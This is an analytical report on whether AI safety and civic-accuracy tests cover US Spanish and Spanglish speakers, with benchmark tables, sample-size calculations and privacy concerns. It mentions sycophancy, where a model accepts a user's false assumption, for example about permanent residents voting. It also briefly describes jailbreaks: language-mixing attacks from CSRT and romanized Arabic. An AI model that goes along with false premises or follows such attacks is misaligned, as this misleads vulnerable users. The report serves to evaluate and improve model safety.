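A Spanish safety test for US immigrants has to specify the country as well as the language, because an answer that is safe in one country can be harmful in another. Chile lets long-term foreign residents vote in national elections, so helping them register to vote is harmless there. In the United States, the same help could lead a permanent resident to commit a crime.

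### Dialect and mixing in 27 safety benchmarks

In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) scored 27 safety benchmarks and ten capability benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, from 0 to 2 on several qualities. Eighteen of the 27 safety benchmarks got zero for coverage of dialects and mixed languages, meaning they used only the standard variety. The average for this coverage was 0.44, the lowest of any quality.

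These scores are rough. When the second author independently rescored 12 benchmarks, the two authors' ratings of dialect coverage agreed only slightly better than chance (0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then resolved their disagreements and tightened the definitions, so the final scores should be more reliable, but the count of 18 could still be off by a few.

Only three benchmarks got a 2, and none was designed around Spanish and English. RabakBench and SGToxicGuard were designed for Singapore, where many people speak Singlish, a variety of English that mixes in Malay, Tamil and Hokkien. The third, CSRT, uses language mixing to attack models.

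A few other tests cover some variation within a language. IndoSafety includes colloquial Indonesian, and AraSafe has prompts from Arabic speakers in eight countries. Two tests that include Spanish give dialect little attention: XSafety, a ten-language benchmark introduced in *All Languages Matter* (2023), and the test for DuoGuard, a filter for harmful text. DuoGuard's developers started from examples that were 81.4% English, with the rest in French, Spanish and German.

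| Test | Spanish? | Dialects or mixing? | Where the prompts came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' joint exercise | No | Hong Kong Cantonese; mixing not tested | Mostly translated from English |
| XSafety | Yes | One score for all Spanish | Translated |
| DuoGuard | Yes | No | Generated from mostly English examples |
| RabakBench | No | Yes, Singlish | Partly local, partly translated or generated |
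| SGToxicGuard | No | Yes, Singlish | Mostly local |
| IndoSafety | No | Colloquial Indonesian and three local languages | Partly local |
| AraSafe | No | Some | Native speakers in eight countries |

Some tests in the table include Spanish and others account for dialect, but none does both. Singapore's tests show that a benchmark can be built around mixed language. Mustafa and Wu credit government investment and Singlish's recognized status, and US Spanish has no obvious counterpart to either.

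Safety tests cover immigrants who speak an Indigenous language even less. Mustafa and Wu found that the tests largely omit the Indigenous languages of the Americas, so for a Mam speaker from Guatemala, they cover neither Mam nor the Spanish that person speaks as a second language.

### How much safety research is only about English

Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020–2024 with "safe" or "safety" in their abstracts, all from the conferences and workshops of the main academic association for language technology. They removed the 28% that weren't about the safety of language models, then recorded which languages each remaining paper studied. The last column is calculated from their counts.

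| Year | English only | Other or several languages | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

They describe the imbalance as growing. The gap did widen in absolute numbers, from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the English-only share hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, and the earlier percentages are based on too few papers to show a clear trend. Research in other languages grew about as fast as research in English, but from a much smaller base.

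Chinese came second, with about a tenth as many papers as English. Spanish appeared mostly in studies of many languages at once, which rarely have room to examine one language closely, let alone its dialects. About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) did not mention that they were about English, so a reader could easily take their results to apply to everyone.

The survey covers one field's conferences and stops in 2024, but other reviews also found a focus on English. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) found that English dominated the openly available datasets for safety research, and that the prompts in them mostly did not reflect how people really use models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) excluded English-only studies, but English still dominated the benchmarks, training methods and attacks in the rest.

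### How translated prompts miss real usage

Translation is the cheapest way to add a language to a test. In PolyGuard, a large collection of safety examples in 17 languages, 77% of the data is machine-translated from English.

The translator may change the content that makes a prompt dangerous. According to Mustafa and Wu, ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text for SafetyBench and toned down other passages, so the team switched to another translation program. Softened prompts make a model look safer than it is. Translations can also be wrong. LinguaSafe reports error rates of 71% for Bengali and 36% for Malay, which a more careful process cut to 12% and 3%. Spanish should have far fewer errors because translation software handles it much better.

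A correct translation can still be unlike anything a user would write. The institutes took a question from the Japanese collection and asked a model in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. The reply was incoherent and drifted into English remarks about where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. This shows that the model was bad at Telugu, but it is very little evidence of how the model protects the privacy of people in India.

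In Spanish, vocabulary is more likely to be the problem. A translator would probably write "documentos falsos" for "fake papers", while a Mexican immigrant might write "papeles chuecos" (crooked papers). A model that recognizes only "documentos falsos" could help with a request it should refuse. It could also misunderstand a worker who asks what to do because "mi patrón quiere que use papeles chuecos" (my boss wants me to use fake papers) and needs advice about their rights.

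Adapting a prompt to the local culture can make a safety test less relevant to US immigrants. CultureGuard, another multilingual safety dataset, replaces references to US Social Security numbers with Aadhaar, India's national identity number, which makes sense for users in India. But if a Spanish version used Spain's or Mexico's identity number instead, the prompt would sound more natural in Madrid or Mexico City and less like a question from Houston.

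Vij and colleagues also list English names in translated prompts as a flaw, because the names make a prompt mix two languages. They are a flaw in a test of pure Telugu, but removing the English from a test for people who write "mi green card" would remove something the test ought to measure.

The best evidence that everyday wording affects safety comes from Indonesia. In IndoSafety's tests, models that seemed safe with prompts in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often when the prompts were in colloquial Indonesian or a local language. Yong and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which models that were safe when users wrote in Arabic script became easier to jailbreak when users wrote Arabic in Latin letters, as many people do online. The differences between US Spanish and standard Spanish are smaller than in either of these cases, since the two share an alphabet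 and nearly all their grammar.

Having native speakers write the prompts helps, but some groups may still be left out. About two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic safety benchmark, came from Egypt. A Spanish test written by native speakers could rely just as heavily on contributors from Mexico.

### What an average can hide

Many multilingual tests report one average for all languages. Yong and colleagues show the risk of this with XSafety results for four early models. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer.

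| Model | English | Spanish | Average of all languages tested | Lowest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (2022) | 99.0 | 91.5 | 85.6 | 62.6 (Bengali) |
| PaLM 2 | 89.7 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 70.1 (Japanese) |
| Llama 2 | 85.4 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 63.5 (Hindi) |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 88.8 | 69.3 | 18.4 (Bengali) |

Vicuna averaged 69.3 across languages, but it failed almost completely in Bengali and scored much higher than 69.3 in Spanish. All four models scored above their own average in Spanish, so the averages understate how safe they were in that language.

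Spanish still scored 4 to 7.5 points below English. ChatGPT fell 1.0 point short of a perfect score in English and 8.5 points short in Spanish, more than eight times as much. These models are long out of date, so the table can't show how large the gap is now.

The single Spanish score is itself an average, and it could hide a group in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the Spanish prompts are in standard Spanish and score 95, while 10% are in US Spanish and score 60:

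(0.9 × 95) + (0.1 × 60) = 91.5

The total is the same as ChatGPT's real score, so nobody who saw only the total would suspect a problem. Even a detailed breakdown can't reveal a problem with US Spanish if the test doesn't include any.

Filters that sit between the user and the model can vary even more by language. On RabakBench, a filter called WildGuard scored 78.9% at detecting harmful text in Singlish and 2.3% in Tamil, although both languages are common in Singapore. The average, about 41%, is far from both scores. WildGuard's developers evaluated it only in English, which may be why it did better on an English-based mixture than on a separate standard language. A similar filter might catch harmful Spanglish more easily than harmful Spanish.

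Automated grading can hide differences too. When the institutes compared a language model's grades with people's, the grades differed on 8.3% of the French answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Often the model being tested had opened with a warning but then given harmful details, and the grading model accepted the answer because of the warning. If a grading model misinterprets a regional word, the mistake could go unnoticed unless a speaker of that variety checks the grades.

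### Is standard Spanish a good enough substitute?

There is a reasonable case that testing in standard Spanish is enough. Spanish training data is abundant, safety training carries over between languages to some extent, and no test can include every dialect. In the newest models, any remaining safety gap between dialects may also be too small to matter.

The argument about data holds for Spanish in general. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large gaps in capability and safety are in languages outside a small, globally dominant group. In tests with MultiJail, a nine-language set of jailbreaks translated from English, models produced harmful output about three times as often in languages with little data as in those with a lot. But a large amount of Spanish data doesn't guarantee that developers have much US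 Spanish, just as it didn't guarantee good results for Chilean vocabulary.

Safety training works better in some languages than in others. *The Language Barrier* (2024) translated the same safety examples into several languages and trained a model on them. Training in a language with plenty of data reduced harmful answers, while training in one with little data hardly helped. Spanish has plenty of data, so safety training in Spanish should reduce harmful answers too. *All Languages Matter* found some evidence that English safety training protects users of other languages, but concluded that developers still need to work on those languages directly.

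Yong and colleagues report that training a model to avoid toxic or prejudiced text transfers well between languages, while training it to refuse harmful requests does not. But Robles and colleagues found that bias-reduction methods transferred poorly to Spanish. The results may conflict because the studies used different bias-reduction methods, or because Robles and colleagues tested stereotypes specific to Latin America.

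Safety training should carry over much more easily from standard to regional Spanish than from English to Spanish. The one matched test of regional Spanish showed almost no loss in reasoning. For a blunt request in correctly spelled Spanish, such as how to make a bomb, a test in standard Spanish is probably a good guide to how a model would respond to a Salvadoran.

On CSRT, attacks that mixed languages within a sentence succeeded 46.7% more often than attacks in English alone. The success rate rose when prompts included more languages or languages with less training data. Ordinary Spanglish, such as a Spanish sentence with one English noun, is a mild form of this mixing, so the figure almost certainly overstates its risk.

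The same study also tested a defense that blocks text that is hard for a language model to predict, on the theory that attacks look strange. It blocked 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries and 87.1% of harmless Bengali ones. The mixed-language queries were odder than "mi green card", and the big chatbots may not use such a filter, but a measure meant to protect users could shut people out because of how they write. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure wrongful refusals, according to Mustafa and Wu, so most would miss this problem.

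No safety test can cover every dialect, but that is a weak reason to cover only the standard variety. The Canadian team chose one variety of Cantonese and one group of users, and stated its choice openly. Cost is still a serious obstacle. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt prompts for RTP-LX, a benchmark in 28 languages. Building AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages, took more than 20 institutions.

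It isn't known whether the gap is small in the newest models. A newer model isn't always safer, even in its developer's own tests. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had. The company then released a successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so outside researchers have only a few months to test a model before another replaces it.

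A small gap would also be hard to detect. If a model gave harmful answers to 1% of prompts in standard Spanish and 2% in US Spanish, a test would need about 2,300 separate prompts in each variety to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The institutes had at most 699 per language. A test of that size might not find a significant difference even if US Spanish speakers got harmful answers twice as often.

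Standard Spanish seems to be an adequate substitute for regional or mixed Spanish when testing obvious requests for dangerous help. It works less well for testing slang, messages that hint at distress, and harmless questions that a filter might block, because the exact wording matters more in those cases.

### False civic information is a separate question

A model can pass every test described so far and still give an immigrant a wrong answer about voting or asylum. The institutes counted an answer about non-violent crime as acceptable if it didn't endorse or enable a crime. A reply that sent an asylum seeker to a notario for legal advice would probably pass, since the model wouldn't be deliberately helping anyone commit fraud. Most safety prompts present the user as a possible offender, not as a possible victim like this asylum seeker.

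*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticizes multilingual safety benchmarks for testing only whether a model refuses, which misses cases where it accepts a user's dangerous assumption. Someone might ask "ya tengo green card, ¿cómo me registro para votar?" (I have a green card now; how do I register to vote?). The model should reply that permanent residents can't vote in federal elections, because accurate registration instructions would be harmful and a refusal would leave the person misinformed.

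Researchers and developers don't agree on whether false information belongs under safety. Yong and colleagues count factual errors as a safety topic, but the institutes' five categories don't include them. Anthropic reports its tests for factual errors under honesty, in its chapter on alignment, and lists elections under safeguards. On factual questions answered without looking anything up, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. This change is worse for users who can't check an answer in English.

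In ISD's 2026 study, the gap between English and Spanish was close to zero for false claims about voting but large for ordinary questions. A safety test with only election rumors would have missed the larger gap.

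## How could tests and systems be made to cover these users?

Testers could ask a model the same civic question in English, standard Spanish, US Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, then compare the answers. ISD has already compared English with standard Spanish on voting, and Bengoetxea and colleagues have compared standard with regional Spanish on reasoning. A single test of all four versions would show how much of any loss of reliability comes from using Spanish, from regional wording and from mixing languages.

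### One question in eight versions

A question about food stamps might have these four wordings:

| Wording | Question |
|---|---|
| English | How do I apply for food stamps in Texas? |
| Standard Spanish | ¿Cómo solicito cupones de alimentos en Texas? |
| US Spanish | ¿Cómo aplico para las estampillas en Texas? |
| Mixed | ¿Cómo aplico para food stamps en Texas? |

Each wording differs from the one above it in only one way, so its baseline is the row before. Dropping "en Texas" from each wording gives eight versions.

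If a question names no state, a good reply may ask where the user lives, and graders shouldn't mark that as incomplete. Testers could send "Texas" as a second message and grade the reply to that. They could also record whether the model's first reply asked for the location, assumed a state or answered for another country. Questions about driver's licenses would test this better than questions about food stamps, which already suggest that the user is in the United States.

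People from several communities should write the US Spanish and mixed versions, since a Salvadoran in Washington and a Cuban in Miami may word the same question differently. Lin and colleagues' checks for natural wording and unchanged meaning would also work for these versions. The meaning check would have caught the Spanish voting questions that left out part of the English version. All eight versions should use standard spelling, and a separate test should cover typing errors.

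For each question, testers would list the facts a person needs, such as the form, the documents, the deadline and any exceptions. Graders would score truth and completeness separately, without seeing how the question was worded. An answer like "Go to the office with your documents" would score well for truth but badly for completeness. Bilingual graders from the users' communities could also judge whether the answer was clear and respectful.

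### How many questions would it take?

Suppose a model gives accurate and complete answers to 71% of questions in standard Spanish and 66% in US Spanish. Behind that five-point fall, the model might lose 12% of the questions, meaning that it answers them well only in standard Spanish, and gain 7% that it answers well only in US Spanish. If *L* is the share lost and *G* the share gained, this is roughly how many question pairs a test needs:

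Pairs = 7.85 × (*L* + *G* − (*L* − *G*)²) / (*L* − *G*)²

Pairs = 7.85 × (0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 590

The 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% significance threshold. In practice, about 600 pairs would do. If the testers used different questions for each wording, they would need far more:

Questions per wording = 7.85 × (0.71 × 0.29 + 0.66 × 0.34) / 0.05² ≈ 1,350

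Pairing helps because a hard question is usually hard in both wordings, so its difficulty mostly cancels out. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains that a paired test is more sensitive when there are more questions, a larger difference, and more agreement between the two sets of results. The saving here, a factor of 2.3, is typical. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons between models, unpaired tests needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as paired tests (range 1.33 to 5.39).

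The 2024 Arizona test had only 25 questions per model and language. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the questions whose result changes. To reach the 5% threshold, at least six of the 25 results would have to get worse, even if none got better. ISD's 150 ordinary questions per model and language could reliably detect a fall of about ten points if 19% of the results changed, as in the example above. Both studies gained some precision by combining several models, but models often fail on the same questions, so testing six models is less informative than testing one model on six times as many questions.

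The questions also need to be independent, as the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) requires. Asking 12 questions about each of the 50 states would produce 600 pairs, but a model that takes "estampillas" to mean postage stamps in Texas will probably do the same in Ohio. If the changes in score for one question had a correlation of just 0.05 across states, the 600 pairs would be worth only about 174:

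600 / (1 + 49 × 0.05) ≈ 174

Some questions would also be lost or gained by chance. Asking the standard version twice would show how often that happens, and averaging several answers to each version would reduce the noise.

Testing both regional wording and language mixing in four communities would require eight comparisons. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one looked significant would still be one in three. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by eight would prevent most of these false alarms, but each community would then need about 960 pairs instead of about 590.

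For one community and one model, the full design would produce 4,800 answers, from 600 questions in eight versions each. Grading them at three minutes per answer would take 240 hours. A team with less money could start with two versions, the standard Spanish and US Spanish ones that name the state, which would take 60 hours to grade.

### Where the questions could come from

Records of real chats are the best evidence of how people write to chatbots. *WildChat* (2024) introduced a public collection of more than a million conversations, with locations no more specific than the state. Researchers could use it to find Spanish messages from Texas, but they couldn't tell which writers were immigrants. The chats would also underrepresent people who have learned to avoid mixing languages or who don't trust a chatbot with questions about their immigration papers.

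Recordings of bilingual conversations contain more spontaneous language, but they include few questions about benefits or voting and no typed messages. They are most useful for checking that a test doesn't mix languages much more than bilingual speakers do.

People from these communities are probably the best main source of test messages. The testers could describe a situation, such as losing a job and needing help to buy food, and ask each person to write what they would send to a chatbot. The instructions shouldn't ask for Spanglish, since people mix languages far more when they are invited to. They also shouldn't contain the terms under test, because someone who has just read "solicitar" is less likely to write "aplicar". Showing the situation in pictures would avoid both problems. People paid to imagine a problem may still write more carefully than people who have one.

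### Can a model write realistic mixed questions?

Having a model write the questions would be much cheaper. In *Conditioning LLMs to Generate Code-Switched Text*, Heredia, Labaka and colleagues (2025) tried to make mixed Spanish-English text written by models more natural. They took real sentences that mixed the two languages, mostly from social media, and had a model called Command R translate them entirely into English. They used the resulting 10,703 training pairs to teach two small Llama models and a translation program to turn the English back into the mixed originals. For comparison, they gave GPT-4o and the larger Llama 3.3 70B five examples each, with no extra training.

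Fourteen people compared the results in pairs, without seeing the English source or knowing who or what had written each sentence. They made 3,150 comparisons, covering 210 source sentences. GPT-4o then judged the same outputs. For each version, the table shows the share of its comparisons that it won, with ties counted as half.

| Version | People's choices | GPT-4o's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Original human sentence | 77% | 71% |
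| Llama 3 8B, trained | 55% | 42% |
| Translation program, trained | 48% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, trained | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-4o, five examples | 39% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, five examples | 35% | 55% |

People clearly preferred the human sentences, and they preferred the small trained models to the large untrained ones. This was partly because the two large models often wrote sentences in only one language, and people had been instructed to consider first whether a sentence mixed languages naturally. GPT-4o apparently gave more weight to fluency.

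The usual automatic scores, which measure how closely an output resembles the human original, barely tracked people's choices, with a correlation of at most 0.09, compared with 0.35 for GPT-4o's judgments. On one set of sentences, a program that returned the English source unchanged scored higher than every model. A developer who relied on these scores could build a Spanglish test that contained hardly any Spanish.

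The results are less encouraging for civic questions than the overall ranking suggests. On the social media sentences, the human originals won 67% of their comparisons and the best model won 53%. On sentences from literary essays, which were unlike the training data, the figures were 87% and 56%. Questions about Medicaid also differ from social media posts. To exclude borrowings, Heredia and colleagues kept only sentences with at least two words in each language. This would remove "necesito cambiar mi appointment" (I need to change my appointment), the kind of sentence immigrants seem most likely to write.

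Errors in meaning are an even bigger problem. One model turned "I wasn't happy because they got hurt" into "i wasn't happy because me dolieron", which loses the meaning that other people were hurt. A similar mistake in a question about who lost a job or who has a green card would change the right answer. Generated questions could therefore be drafts for community members to correct, but not a finished test.

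### The risk to people whose questions are stored

Immigrants may have good reason to keep their questions out of a public dataset. *WildChat*'s developers removed identifying details, but *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that the collection still contained deeply personal disclosures. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from a separate collection of complete ChatGPT histories.

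Zaman and Garimella also tested whether deleting such details is enough. They removed the messages in which 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan described themselves, then had Llama 3.3 70B guess each person's country from the remaining messages. It scored 0.86 out of 1. Brazilians who wrote in Portuguese were presumably easy to identify, and the model got the country wrong for about half of the Pakistanis, so it would probably be worse at telling a Honduran from a Salvadoran. But a dialect test has to keep the regional words, which are clues to where someone is from.

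A single question reveals much less about a person than a long history does, so researchers can reduce the risk by publishing questions separately, with nothing to link those from the same person. Consent also matters, and the people in this study agreed to donate their histories and were paid. But consent has limits, because a woman who donates a question about her husband's asylum case also reveals something about him.

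US immigration authorities ask technology companies for information about users. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent nearly 500 administrative subpoenas to Meta, Google and Twitter between 2018 and 2020, according to *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. ICE's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, sent 21 to Reddit in the second half of 2025. Agencies can issue administrative subpoenas without a judge's approval, and these typically sought basic account data, not messages.

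OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires US agencies to get a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations, but only a subpoena for other account information. The company tells users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances. The policy also makes an exception to the usual legal process for emergencies that threaten someone's life. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2026) argues that both prompts and replies count as the contents of communications under federal law.

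Stanford CIS (2025) describes what was then the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The case involved Homeland Security Investigations, a part of ICE, but concerned child exploitation, not immigration status. Private lawsuits can also reach stored chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) objects to the newspaper's demand for 20 million conversations.

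These rules concern companies that run chatbots. A university or community group that copies immigrants' questions into its own files may not have the same legal protection or lawyers. The safest course is to collect questions about invented people and keep no record of who wrote them.

Privacy advice can also make answers less accurate. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *Personal Digital Security Resource* (2026) suggests replacing "I'm undocumented and need to know my rights" with a question about the general rights of immigrants when they encounter ICE. That is sensible for this question, but a general question about registering to vote could get an answer that applies only to citizens. Users can avoid this by asking about someone else, as in "¿Puede votar una persona con green card?" (can a person with a green card vote?), which includes the immigration status without saying that it is the writer's.

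### Which remedies are likely to help?

Asking users which state they live in is the easiest way to prevent answers about the wrong place. None of the tests described so far measured how many errors this prevents, but the eight-version design would. Asking could raise the score by roughly as much as the difference between questions that name a state and questions that don't, at most.

Capdevila and colleagues argue that a model should instead infer the user's locale from location data and from the way they write. For immigrants, these two clues often conflict. Someone in Houston may write Honduran Spanish, for example. A system with a single "locale" setting could misunderstand their vocabulary if it is set to the US, or explain Honduran license rules instead of Texas ones if it is set to Honduras. It should therefore store location and dialect separately.

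Giving the model reliable official information should do more to make answers complete. In ISD's study, answers with sources were complete far more often than those without, though searching may not have been the cause. A maintained set of deadlines and requirements seems more promising than an open web search. For federal programs, the system should retrieve both the Spanish and English pages, since the English one is authoritative and may be more complete.

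ChatGPT already uses this approach with voting data from Democracy Works, but OpenAI hasn't published results for Spanish. Researchers could repeat ISD's Spanish questions in the app and compare the scores with those from June. A rise wouldn't be entirely due to the new data, because ISD tested GPT-5.5 outside the app and OpenAI has since released newer models. Testing the current model with and without the data would give a clearer result, but only OpenAI could easily do that.

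A system could also rewrite a question in standard language before answering it. This recovered some but not all of the loss for African American English. Heredia and colleagues' first step was this kind of rewriting, and their results suggest it could work for mixed Spanish and English. Two people rated 100 of Command R's English translations at 4.6 out of 5 for fluency and 4.5 for keeping the meaning. In another sample of 100, editors left 75 unchanged.

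Even a fluent rewrite can lose a clue, as happens when "tengo parole" is translated into English, so the model should receive the original question along with the rewritten one. Only telling a model that a question mixes languages is riskier, because this helped one model in the French experiment and hurt another.

In the same experiment, training on mixed text recovered part of the performance that one small model had lost, but large models have less to regain. Training on US Spanish could still help with words such as "soportar" or "aplazamiento", which a model may confidently misread, though the improvement might barely change a general accuracy score.

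Human review is the most reliable way to catch a misleading term, but reviewers can't check every live reply before a user sees it. An agency or community group could instead have bilingual staff check prepared answers to the most common questions, test them on local readers and update them when a rule changes. The chatbot could use those answers where they fit and refer people with complicated cases to a lawyer or caseworker.

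Current evidence suggests that giving models verified local information should take priority over training them on regional dialects. Missing details accounted for most of the measured gap between English and Spanish voting answers, and the one matched test of regional Spanish found almost no loss in performance. The priority would change if tests with real civic questions showed a large dialect gap.

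### Should a chatbot write Spanglish back?

A chatbot that copies its users' way of writing may annoy or offend them. This is a good objection to some designs but not to testing on US Spanish, because a model can understand "aseguranza" and still use "seguro" in its reply.

The largest relevant study is about English. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025), 498 speakers of African American English watched short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of someone's watch. A simulated language model offered suggestions in standard English for one video and in the dialect for the other. Participants relied more on the standard version, trusted it more and preferred it, although the researchers had expected them to trust and rely on the dialect version more. A second group, 487 speakers of queer slang, also relied more on standard English but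 showed no significant preference.

People can dislike a model's imitation of their dialect without finding it insulting. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans on average disagreed that model-written text in African American English was offensive or mocking. Whether a chatbot writes or speaks may also matter. *Finding A Voice* (2025) reports that speakers of the dialect responded poorly to chatbots that wrote in it, but liked spoken ones with an African American voice and only subtle features of the dialect.

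How closely a reply imitates the user's own writing also matters. In *DialectLLM* (2026), speakers of six varieties of English compared two kinds of reply in their own variety, one suited to an assistant and one with the colloquial features of a user's message. The share who preferred the assistant-like reply ranged from 53% for Indian English to 99% for Irish English. Some described the other kind as too colloquial or informal.

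The evidence on mixing languages is more favorable. In *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?*, Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues (2020) studied 91 people in India who chatted first with a bot that used English and then with one that mixed Hindi and English. For half of them, the second bot mixed languages in every message. For the rest, it began in English, added a little Hindi, and backed off if the user didn't follow. Bush and colleagues summarize the result as showing that users prefer bots that can mix languages and that gentle nudging is a low-risk policy. But everyone met the English bot first, so some of the preference could be due to novelty.

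With Spanish, how predictably a chatbot switches languages seems to matter more than whether it switches at all. In an experiment by Geckt and colleagues, when the chatbot switched the language of whole messages at random, participants found it harder to communicate and rated their enjoyment at 70 out of 100, compared with 84 when the researchers didn't alter its replies. When it always replied in whichever language the user hadn't just used, enjoyment didn't fall significantly. But the participants were following a route on a map, and someone worried about deportation might want a more formal tone, as the English studies suggest.

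Users rarely say which language they want. *OLA* (2026) examined 335 mixed Korean–English conversations and found that users specified the language of the reply in only about 13%, many of which were requests for translations. A wrong guess by the model can irritate the user. One of Bush and colleagues' students wrote in Papiamentu, got a reply in Spanish and answered, "Speak Papiamentu!"

When a civic question is mostly in Spanish, a sensible default is to reply in plain Spanish and add the official English name of each form or program in parentheses, so the user can recognize it on a letter or an office door. Users should also be able to ask for a different style. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* similarly recommends letting Black Americans switch a model to African American English when they choose.
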